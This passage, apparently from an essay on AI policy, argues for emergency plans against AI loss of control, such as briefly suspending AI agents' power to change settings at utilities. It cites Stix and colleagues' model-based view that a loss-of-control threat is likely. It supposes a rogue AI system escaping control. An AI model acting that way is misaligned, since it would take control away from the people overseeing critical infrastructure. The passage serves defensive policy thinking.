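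A crisis plan could tighten those limits during an alert. After a serious near miss abroad, for example, a government could ask power and water companies to suspend, for a few days, their agents' ability to change settings. This would be far cheaper than shutting down data centres, and the government would not need to find the rogue system first.

Stix and colleagues think society is very likely to face a threat of loss of control eventually, a judgement they base on a theoretical model rather than data. They recommend "easy-to-enact emergency response plans" alongside strict testing and monitoring. Even if the worst case is hopeless, the sceptic's conclusion does not follow, because responding early can still do a great deal of good by stopping a smaller accident from growing.
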